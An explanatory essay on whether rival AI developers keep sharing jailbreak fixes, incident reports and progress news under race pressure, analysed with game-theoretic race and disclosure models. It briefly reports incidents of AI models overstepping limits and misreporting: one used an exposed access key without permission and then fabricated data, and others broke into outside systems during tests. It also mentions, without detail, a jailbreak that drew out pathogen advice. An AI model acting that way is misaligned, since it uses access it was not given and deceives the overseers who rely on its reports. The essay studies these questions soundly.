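# Whether AI developers keep disclosing to one another when they believe they are in a race

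## What do AI developers disclose, and what does it mean to believe in a race?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, staff and investment, but they also publish reports on how they tested their models, warn one another about attacks and sometimes admit to accidents. A disclosure is voluntary when a company gives such information to a rival, a third party, a government or the public without being legally required to. It is unclear whether companies will keep making voluntary disclosures once each believes that losing to the others would be a catastrophe.

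Suppose the safety team at one developer finds a jailbreak, a wording that gets past its model's refusals and draws out usable advice on making a pathogen more dangerous. The team repairs its own model within days. The jailbreak probably works on a rival's model too, because the rival built it in much the same way from much the same text. The team could call the rival and tell it what to check. But the call saves the rival weeks of searching, which matters a lot if the two companies are a month apart, and it may reveal how the team runs its tests and how much its model knows about pathogens. If the team says nothing, anyone who finds the jailbreak could use it on the rival's model to get the same advice, and people could be harmed.

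Sometimes a contract determines whom an outsider can tell about a jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an opinion piece, criticises the programmes through which outsiders report jailbreaks for almost always binding them to secrecy. An outsider willing to tell two companies may therefore be allowed to tell only one.

### What there is to tell, and to whom

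The jailbreak is a piece of safety knowledge, meaning information on how to find, prevent or fix dangerous behaviour in an AI system. Rivals do share such knowledge. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published its findings. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* relays an interview in which Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, argued for such collaboration despite a "war for talent, users, and the best products". The exercise covered only models already available to the public, and OpenAI had launched a newer one, GPT-5, by the time the results came out, so it shows rivals sharing when they had fairly little to lose by it.

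An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what it was authorised to do. A near miss stops short of harm. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six cases from the training and testing of its own models. In one, a model found an access key that someone had left exposed in public code, used it without permission, failed to get the data it was looking for and made the data up, according to *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* (Anews, 2026).

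Position information concerns how capable a developer's systems are and how close it is to its goal. "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, contains an example. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the companies believe they are on the verge of automating AI research. This gives readers a rough idea of where the companies are in the race, or where they think they are.

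Race pressure may not affect all these disclosures in the same way. A jailbreak fix makes a developer that has it safer and perhaps a little faster, an accident report embarrasses the developer that files it, and news of a lead can change how hard the other developers race. But real messages mix these kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry non-profit through which several leading developers share safety and security information, includes "capabilities of concern" in what its members may exchange. A company that warns its rivals that its new model can break into hospital networks gives them safety knowledge, but also reveals that it has such a model.

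Disclosures also differ by recipient. A company can tell a rival directly, go through a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) or an outside evaluator, brief a government, or publish to everyone. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing among companies, which runs both ways and depends on trust, from formal incident reporting, which runs one way, to an authority, and is usually required by law. Required reports fall outside voluntary disclosure, but a company may also brief an agency without being asked. The same brief warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive disadvantage. The FMF speaks for its member companies, which have their own reasons to want narrow reporting duties, so its concern about penalties deserves somewhat less weight. Its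 concern about competitive disadvantage is harder to dismiss, because the companies' own association is conceding that rivalry can stop them from sharing.

### A race, and the belief in one

A perceived race is the belief that rivals are competing for a prize that goes mainly to whoever finishes first, whether or not the belief is true. The belief itself affects disclosure, because a developer that wrongly thinks second place means ruin will guard its secrets just as closely as one that is right. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that governments act on the downsides they perceive.

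People mean different things when they call such a race "existential." A company that loses could go bankrupt or become irrelevant, and a nation that loses could end up at the mercy of a rival state. For humanity, the fear is extinction or permanent loss of control over AI, in which case the company that finished first would lose too.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example that shows how much the national and the human senses can differ. The United States is about to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds ASI, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad compares 10% with 20% and goes ahead. Someone who cares only about human survival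 would hold back if a Chinese project also carried a 10% risk of losing control (an assumption added here for illustration), because the overall chance of losing control would then be 2% instead of 10%.

What a developer fears for also affects its reasons to disclose. One that fears for humanity has a strong reason to tell its rival about the jailbreak, because a disaster at the rival would harm it too. One that fears for its company or country has a weaker reason to tell, and sometimes a reason to stay quiet.

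Public statements suggest that some of the people in charge believe whoever comes first in AI will take nearly everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes two of them. US president Donald Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, and a month earlier Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Both were talking about nations. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement is closer to the companies' own situation, because it argues that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Acknowledging this pressure is a weaker claim than saying that the first takes nearly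 everything, but a belief in the stronger claim would produce the same pressure.

How companies act under a deadline may be better evidence than what they sign. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. This account comes from New York Times reporting carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. It shows that the executives were in a hurry, but not whether anyone there thought the company's survival was at stake.

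Others deny that the race framing is accurate. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe the story, but others may be inflating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. If some are inflating it, public statements overstate how many people believe in the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is only about the two countries, however, and the rivalry among American companies is real. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story becomes widely accepted.

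They also doubt that a US–China race is under way, because AI shows little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. That is reasonable evidence about a race between states, but it causes a problem here, because if openness proves that nobody is racing, then by definition disclosure can never survive a race. It seems better to identify a perceived race by what people believe about the prize, and then observe how secretive they are.

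### Two games a developer might think it is in

Game theorists describe situations like the jailbreak call with four payoffs, whose order determines which game the developers are playing. T is what a developer gets by exploiting its rival, keeping quiet while the rival tells. S is what a developer gets when it tells and the rival keeps quiet. R is what each gets when both cooperate by telling, and P is what each gets when neither tells.

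In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R, R than P, and P than S. In this table A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B tells | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A tells** | R, R = 10, 10 | S, T = 0, 12 |
| **A keeps quiet** | T, S = 12, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

If B tells, A gets 12 by keeping quiet and 10 by telling. If B keeps quiet, A gets 1 by keeping quiet and 0 by telling. So A keeps quiet whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 10 if both had told.

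The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each could catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, and the numbers below are theirs, with A's payoff again first. Only T has changed, from 12 to 2:

| | B tells | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A tells** | R, R = 10, 10 | S, T = 0, 2 |
| **A keeps quiet** | T, S = 2, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

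Now A gains less from exploiting a rival who tells than from telling too. A does best by telling if B tells and by keeping quiet if B keeps quiet, so there are two stable outcomes, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will tell with probability p, telling is worth 10p to A and keeping quiet is worth 2p + (1 − p). Telling is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual telling were worth only 3, A would need to be more than 50% confident. The worse the alternative to cooperation looks, the less trust cooperation needs. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because A does better by keeping quiet even if B is certain to tell.

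Researchers disagree about which of these games describes AI, and nearly all of the dispute is about whether to race or to pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing in order to reject it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable people at most mental work.) Katzke and Futerman argue for the stag hunt, because even the winner of a race to ASI would risk war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power. Their argument depends on leaders seeing those dangers. If a government thinks that ASI will be easy to control and that its rivals will not strike first, T is again greater than R.

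Roussel and colleagues build that dependence into a model of two states. When the states are nearly level and think losing control would do little harm, both race. The model calls this "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma. If they think the harm would be great enough, they can move into "Trust", a coordination problem like the stag hunt. In "Subversion", the leader would rather pause and the laggard would rather race, so two developers may not face the same incentives.

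A race also does not always pose a dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an unsafe player earns 2.4 per round against a safe player and 2 against another unsafe one, while a safe player earns 1 against another safe player and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Two unsafe players therefore do better in each round than two safe ones, and game theorists call this ordering of payoffs Deadlock. Only the risk that builds up over the whole race can make mutual safety the better outcome. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − p), where p here is the maximum chance that accumulated risk wipes out a player's winnings. Mutual safety has the higher expected payoff only if p exceeds about 13%. Players who think the risk is lower than that have no common interest in caution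 that anyone could appeal to.

Disclosure is a smaller choice than racing or pausing, and a developer can share information with a rival while still racing at full speed. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. If that pairing carries over to disclosure, a developer might face a stag hunt over sharing jailbreak fixes and a prisoner's dilemma over sharing its progress, with the same rival at the same time. This is a guess based on the paper's classification, and nobody has measured whether it holds for disclosure.

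How to keep developers disclosing depends on whether they are in a one-off prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, reassurance does not help. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for silence or the prospect of future dealings. In a stag hunt, it may be enough for each developer to see that the other is still disclosing. Mistaking a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma can also be self-confirming. The mistaken developer stays silent, its rival notices and does the same, and both conclude that they had read the situation correctly.

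### What would count as survival

Disclosure survives race pressure if developers keep sharing truthful, timely information, including bad news about themselves. Counting documents is not enough to measure this, because a developer could publish every month while race pressure led it to leave out anything of substance.

Disclosure continues only if it keeps reaching the people who can use it. A company that stops warning rivals and puts out more press releases has not kept up its disclosure. Truthful disclosure avoids both false statements and misleading omissions, though outsiders can rarely check for the omissions. Timely disclosure arrives while the recipient can still act on it. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, a testing firm, told four developers in late July 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during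 its tests, and that the companies then told the public separately, with Google last. Google's announcement could have been late even if it was accurate.

Bad news about itself is probably the hardest of the four kinds of information for a developer to disclose. It loses little by warning others about a criminal gang and nothing by boasting about a new model. OpenAI's six cases are bad news about itself, but Anews reports that the company called them an initial set, not a full account. Because OpenAI chose the six, outsiders can't tell from them what the other cases look like.

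For all four tests, the informative cases are those in which a developer disclosed even though it believed it was in a race and had something to lose by doing so. Disclosure between companies that feel safe from each other is welcome, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if they felt threatened.

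## What does a developer gain and lose by telling a rival something?

A developer that tells its rival how to fix a jailbreak makes a disaster at the rival less likely, but may also make the rival more likely to win. Which effect matters more depends largely on how much the developer would mind losing to a rival whose AI turned out to be safe. A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates why, though nobody has fitted it to real companies.

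### A one-time decision

Developers A and B race to build a system, and the winner's system either is safe or causes a disaster that ruins both. A values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a safe win by B at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad A thinks B's safe win would be. If e = 0, A is as happy with a safe win by B as with its own, and if e = 1, A thinks B's safe win would be as bad as a disaster. The scale comes from a race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

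A wins with probability p, and B with probability 1 − p. Each developer's "safety" is the chance that its system is safe if it wins. Before A says anything, its prospects are worth

p × (A's safety) + (1 − p)(1 − e) × (B's safety).

Now A tells B something that raises B's safety by σ and lowers A's own chance of winning by λ. If B was going to win anyway, its win is now more likely to be safe, and this is worth (1 − p)(1 − e)σ to A. But with probability λ, B wins a race that A would have won. A then gives up its own chance of a safe win and gets B's improved chance, marked down for enmity. The net gain from disclosing is

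(1 − p)(1 − e)σ − λ[A's safety − (1 − e)(B's safety + σ)].

Suppose the race is even (p = 0.5), both safety levels are 0.8, and the disclosure raises B's safety by 0.1 but lowers A's chance of winning by two percentage points (λ = 0.02). At e = 0.2, A gains 0.04 from B's extra safety and loses less than 0.002 from its lower chance of winning, for a net gain of about 0.038. At e = 0.9, A gains only 0.005 and loses 0.014, for a net loss of 0.009. Disclosure stops benefiting A near e = 0.76.

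Enmity reduces what A gains from a safer rival and increases what A loses by helping that rival win. At e = 1, A gains nothing from making B safer, however dangerous B's system is, so any loss of position is enough to stop disclosure. At e = 0.2, the gain would offset the loss of A's entire chance of winning. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) quotes OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it came close to building AGI first. A company could keep such a promise willingly only if its enmity towards the other project were low.

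The leader in a race also has less reason to disclose, because its rival's safety matters only if the rival wins. If A's chance of winning is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same disclosure stops being worthwhile at an enmity of about 0.43.

Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits, fines and bad press, whatever the rival does with the information. These effects are a further term, c, to subtract from the net gain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they reveal about their models, finds that they disclose less about risks than about capabilities. It suggests that this is because capability results help to sell a model, while reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits from customers harmed by those risks. For a flattering result, c may be negative.

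### Which information costs most to share

The table applies the calculation to five disclosures, assuming an even race and safety levels of 0.8 for both developers. The sizes of σ, λ and c are guesses, so the signs and rough order of the results matter more than the exact figures.

| Disclosure | σ | λ | c | Net gain at e = 0.2 | Net gain at e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about outside attackers | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | +0.008 | +0.001 |
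| Fix for a jailbreak | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 | +0.019 | −0.001 |
| Report of one's own accident | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.02 | −0.001 | −0.021 |
| Research method with high spillover | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.032 | −0.066 |
| News of one's own progress | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.003 | −0.014 |

Developers lose the least by sharing warnings about outside attackers. If a criminal group is using stolen accounts to misuse several companies' models, a rival learns almost nothing from a description of the group about how to build a better model, and sending the description does not embarrass the company. The gain is small but stays positive at any enmity below 1. Developers who share such warnings may therefore still be fierce rivals in everything else.

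A developer loses the most ground by sharing a research method with high spillover, meaning that much of it helps the rival go faster as well as more safely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is probably an example, since a model that does what users want is both more reliable and easier to sell. Sharing the method is the most valuable disclosure in the table when enmity is low, because A cares about the large safety gain and hardly minds the lost position, but it is by far the worst when enmity is high. Race pressure is therefore likely to stop developers from sharing the safety research that would help rivals most, while barely affecting warnings about criminals.

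Economists use "spillover" more broadly, for any benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because each company pays the whole cost of its research up front, while others get much of the benefit. So a developer that expects to give its findings away may not look for them. The paper suggests pooling the cost. If companies had to insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, they would in effect belong to a joint venture on safety research.

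The main obstacle to sharing an accident report is the legal and reputational cost, c. Halving its value in the table would turn the small loss at e = 0.2 into a gain of about 0.009, but at e = 0.9 sharing the report would remain a slight loss even if c were zero. Legal protection for companies that report accidents can therefore encourage disclosure between rivals who roughly trust one another, but it cannot by itself persuade a developer that dreads its rival's victory.

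Telling B about A's progress does not make B safer, so in this calculation A only loses by doing it. In practice, companies often announce progress because it attracts customers and investors. The calculation also holds B's behaviour fixed, but learning that A is ahead may make B race harder or give up.

The model leaves out another reason to disclose. It assumes that an unsafe system does harm only if its maker wins, but a real accident at a losing company could kill people or bring restrictions on the whole industry long before anyone wins. A developer that fears such an accident has some reason to help its rival even at e = 1.

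### Why silence is not always a confession

In some markets, buyers assume the worst about a seller that keeps quiet, so a developer that hopes nobody will think worse of it for its silence may be mistaken. Grossman (1981) showed this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using the example of a seller of closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller can label a box precisely, vaguely or not at all, but cannot lie, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. A buyer can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. Similarly, a box labelled "at least six" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers pay only for the worst box that fits the label, so the seller does best by stating the exact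 number.

The owner of a full box has the most to gain from labelling it. Once full boxes have labels, buyers expect less of the rest, so the owner of the next-fullest box has a reason to label it too, and so on down. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. The customer responds to any gap with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to show everything. Neither argument relies on reputation. Grossman assumes that buyer and seller will never deal with each other again, to give the seller the strongest reason to hide information.

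If unravelling worked for AI developers, the public would assume the worst about any risk a company left out of its system card, which is its public report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Companies would then report everything, even without a law requiring it. But unravelling requires that people can verify the claims, that disclosing has almost no downside for the company, and that the audience knows the information exists. None of these conditions fully holds for AI developers.

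Outsiders can rarely check whether a model is safe. Askell and her co-authors note that even experts struggle to predict when a neural network will fail, and that nobody can try every possible input. According to the Transparency Index, only 4 of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. A developer's claim that its model is safe is therefore closer to Grossman's cautionary example, a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, than to a count of apples.

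Outside assessors could make such claims easier to verify, but only if they publish their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers assessors who work inside a developer, warns that if the findings stay secret, outsiders cannot judge the scope or quality of the review. People might then take the developer's mere participation as proof of good practice. Grossman's alternative is a guarantee against breakdown, which a seller can offer even when buyers cannot inspect the product. This works for cars, but Askell and her co-authors note that a large AI disaster could cost more than a company or its insurer could pay, which would make the guarantee worth little.

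If disclosing has a downside, the result changes even when every claim is verifiable. Suppose that labelling a box costs as much as ten apples, and that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to 100. A seller with 30 apples still labels the box, because the 20 left after the cost of the label is more than an unlabelled box would bring. But sellers with fewer than about 20 apples stay quiet, and buyers pay for the average unlabelled box, which holds about ten, even when the one they get is empty. For a developer, disclosing might lead to a lawsuit or a loss of position. A careful developer may stay silent to protect its methods, which lets a careless one stay silent without revealing that it is careless.

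The audience must also know that there is something to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and hides bad ones, and some information always stays hidden because buyers cannot tell a hidden failure from an inconclusive test. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, find that a monopolist becomes less likely to disclose an undesirable feature as the share of consumers who are unaware of it grows. Near misses inside an AI company fit this pattern, because the public doesn't know how many there were and so cannot hold the undisclosed ones against the company.

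A developer can publish a document and still hide changes to it. Twelve developers published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and *Silent Revision* (2026) measures how often developers change such frameworks without saying so. It considers an innocent explanation, that the people who write the list of changes record the ones they intended and overlook the rest. That would explain random gaps in the list, but not gaps that mostly favour the developer. Whether or not an omission is deliberate, a reader who does not compare versions will not know that anything was left out, and so cannot infer anything from it.

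*Silent Revision* reports that successive editions of the Transparency Index found that openness improved at first and then declined. If unravelling were at work, the market would punish silence, and developers should have disclosed more as audiences learned what to ask for. The decline could have other causes, but it is hard to reconcile with that prediction.

The argument fits public reports better than calls between rivals. A developer does not need its rival's good opinion the way the apple seller needs the buyer to think well of the box, and a rival that assumes the worst about the developer may simply race harder.

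### What makes rivals more willing to cooperate

The calculation considers A's choice alone, but A may also want to know whether B would do the same. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, treat responsible development as a game in which each company either cooperates, by investing an acceptable amount in safety, or defects. As in the stag hunt, A's better choice depends on the payoffs and on how likely A thinks B is to cooperate. Five factors therefore favour cooperation. One is greater confidence that the other company will cooperate (High Trust). The other four change the payoffs: a greater reward for mutual cooperation (Shared Upside), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (Low Exposure), a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator (Low Advantage) and a worse result when both defect (Shared Downside). For instance, if the gain from exploiting a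 rival in the earlier prisoner's dilemma fell from 12 to 9, a developer more than 50% confident that its rival would cooperate would do better by cooperating too.

Askell and colleagues expect close races and high enmity to make cooperation harder. When the leaders are close, a company gains more by exploiting a cautious rival, so each trusts the other less. High enmity makes it worse to cooperate and then lose. Both points fit the disclosure calculation, but the paper also identifies a benefit that the calculation omits. A company that is open about its intentions and actions gives others reason to trust it, and they may become more open in return. Distrust can spread in the same way. Repeated dealings strengthen the incentive to build trust early.

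They acknowledge that several of their assumptions are open to doubt. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, although in many markets later entrants do better. They also assume that each company can see what the other is doing, but a real company may not know whether its rival has kept an agreement.

Two 2026 papers examine Shared Downside, one of the five factors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two profit-maximising companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. In the pattern of restraint it studies, the company that is behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a two-company model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which perpetual racing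 can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A developer can therefore gain by sharing news of its progress if this keeps both sides slow, even though sharing brought only losses in the one-time calculation.

But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, which gives companies too little incentive to prevent them. Fear of a disaster may restrain two rivals who both expect to suffer from it, but it does much less to prevent harms that fall only on others.

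### When safety knowledge leads to more risk

If A shares a safety method and B adopts it, B may respond by moving faster and taking risks it would previously have avoided. Total risk then falls by less than expected, or not at all. This is called risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* traces the idea to a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

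Risk compensation lowers σ and raises λ. If B keeps half of the safety gain from the original example and trades the rest for speed, σ might fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and λ might rise from 0.02 to 0.04. Disclosure would then gain A only 0.015 at an enmity of e = 0.2, and it would stop being worthwhile at about e = 0.46 instead of 0.76.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, shows how research that makes a technology safer can raise the total risk. Two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, and each decides whether to use it now or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. In one worked case, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If each use of the most powerful version available carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states use it. Between about 17% and 20%,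 the state that is behind waits. Above about 20%, the leader waits as well. Research that reduced the chance of disaster from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the total risk, because both states would stop waiting.

A large enough safety improvement still reduces the total risk, because once both states use their most powerful versions at every stage, they cannot become any more reckless. High enmity brings them to that point sooner, since hostile rivals use those versions even when doing so is very dangerous. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that safety gains reduce risk more reliably at high enmity, although enmity itself never makes the race safer and often makes it more dangerous. This limits what voluntary disclosure can achieve, because the hostile rivals who would benefit more reliably from shared safety knowledge refuse to share it. Friendly rivals are the most willing to share,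 but they are also the most likely to still be acting cautiously, so they could offset a safety gain by taking more risks.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets anyone explore a related model, which covers companies as well as states. Each company trades safety against performance, and a breakthrough lets it have more of either. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that when every company adopts a breakthrough, competition can wipe out its whole benefit. The exception is when companies are already so close to their maximum performance that going further would be prohibitively expensive, so the breakthrough is useful to them mainly for becoming safer.

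The two models differ on how likely a shared safety gain is to raise the total risk. Modeling Cooperation calls this an edge case that needs restrictive assumptions and is very unlikely in practice. The increase in risk in Stafford and colleagues' model probably comes partly from its design. States in the model choose among only a few versions of the technology, so a small improvement can switch them from waiting to the riskiest choice. It seems safer to conclude that competition can cancel much of a safety gain than to conclude that sharing will often do harm.

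Safety improvements can lead a developer to take more risks even without competition. *Notes on risk compensation*, which considers a single company, points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. Compensation is much stronger in stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins. The paper leaves open how large the effect is in AI, but a race in which a month's lead matters looks more like stock-car racing than commercial aviation.

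Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it is good enough to reduce the danger substantially. That advice suits a general method for making powerful systems more reliable, because a rival could use the method to justify an earlier release. It is much less suited to a warning about a particular criminal group, which gives the rival little reason to release sooner and loses its value if it arrives late.

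## Does knowing how close rivals are make a race safer?

Publishing the gap between developers could make a race more dangerous or safer, probably depending on the size of the gap. A rival that is a week behind may drop its precautions to catch up, while one that is three years behind may decide it has no chance and give up.

### A race in which ignorance is safest

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Payoffs follow the same scale as before, so a rival's safe win is worth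 1 − e. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because going from complete safety to no precautions adds only one point to a team's score.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the higher chance of winning adds εes/μ to the team's expected payoff. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(ne), capped at 1. With two teams and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 at e = 1, so the risk of disaster is 50%. At e = 0.5, safety reaches 1 and the risk is zero.

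Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability. The strongest team will win, but the team behind it limits how careful it can be. Say the leader is ahead by 0.2, e is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. The follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.5) × 0.4, which is 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, capped at 1, and a leader with no lead takes no precautions. Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might draw when μ = 1, the risk is 67% at e = 1 and 42% at e = 0.5.

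Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but nobody else's. A team's safety is then x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take the fewest precautions. A weak team rarely expects to win, and its precautions matter only if it does, so it has little to lose by cutting them.

The table shows the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

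| μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The paper is best known for its conclusion that more information makes the race more dangerous, and total ignorance is the safest case in every row. But a developer deciding whether to publish is choosing between the last two columns, because it already has a fair idea of its own capability whether or not it publishes. Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of total ignorance by arguing that researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That was reasonable in 2013. It is less convincing for companies that test each new model before releasing it, although they still don't know how much work remains.

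In the last two columns, publishing capabilities lowers the risk when μ = 1 and enmity is moderate, makes no difference when μ = 1 and enmity is at its highest, and raises the risk in both rows where μ = 2. When capabilities are secret, a reckless winner emerges only if every team is weak, but when they are public, one emerges if the top two teams are close. As μ grows, the top two are still close fairly often, while it becomes rare for every team to be weak.

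More competitors usually increase the risk. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk under full publicity from 42% to 67%.

### When the stronger team can still lose

In Armstrong's race the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider this unrealistic, because research involves luck. They keep the rest of the set-up for two rival states, but a state that is ahead by some margin in score wins only with probability

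1 / (1 + exp(−m × margin)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If two rivals are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% when m = 1 and to 88% when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader wins for certain, as it does in Armstrong's model.

Publishing capabilities now has two opposite effects. If rivals discover they are far apart, they compete less, since the one behind sees little point in taking risks and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they discover they are close, both cut their precautions to get ahead. Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is larger. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, secrecy is more dangerous than publicity when m is below 6 and less dangerous above that. When m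 is close to zero, the race is safe either way, because cutting corners achieves almost nothing.

As m falls, a race becomes safer faster under publicity than under secrecy. Two rivals who know they are level gain a lot from a small cut in safety when m is high but very little when it is low, so both quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from a weak rival that suspects it is behind. Its chances depend much less on a close finish, so it keeps taking risks at levels of m where two well-informed rivals would already be more careful.

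The crossing point of 6 applies only to that example. With μ = 1 and e = 0.9, publicity is still slightly safer than secrecy under Armstrong's formulas for the most decisive race possible, with a risk of 63% against 65%. There is therefore no universal value of m above which developers should stop publishing. But in other cases too, telling close rivals that they are close becomes more dangerous as a small lead becomes more valuable.

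Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work. They expect it to be high near the end of a race, or when each new system is an improved version of the last. If they are right, openness about progress would be most useful early in a race and most dangerous near the end.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, each rival benefits less from its own caution, so both take less care and the total risk rises. This matches AI better than Armstrong's version does.

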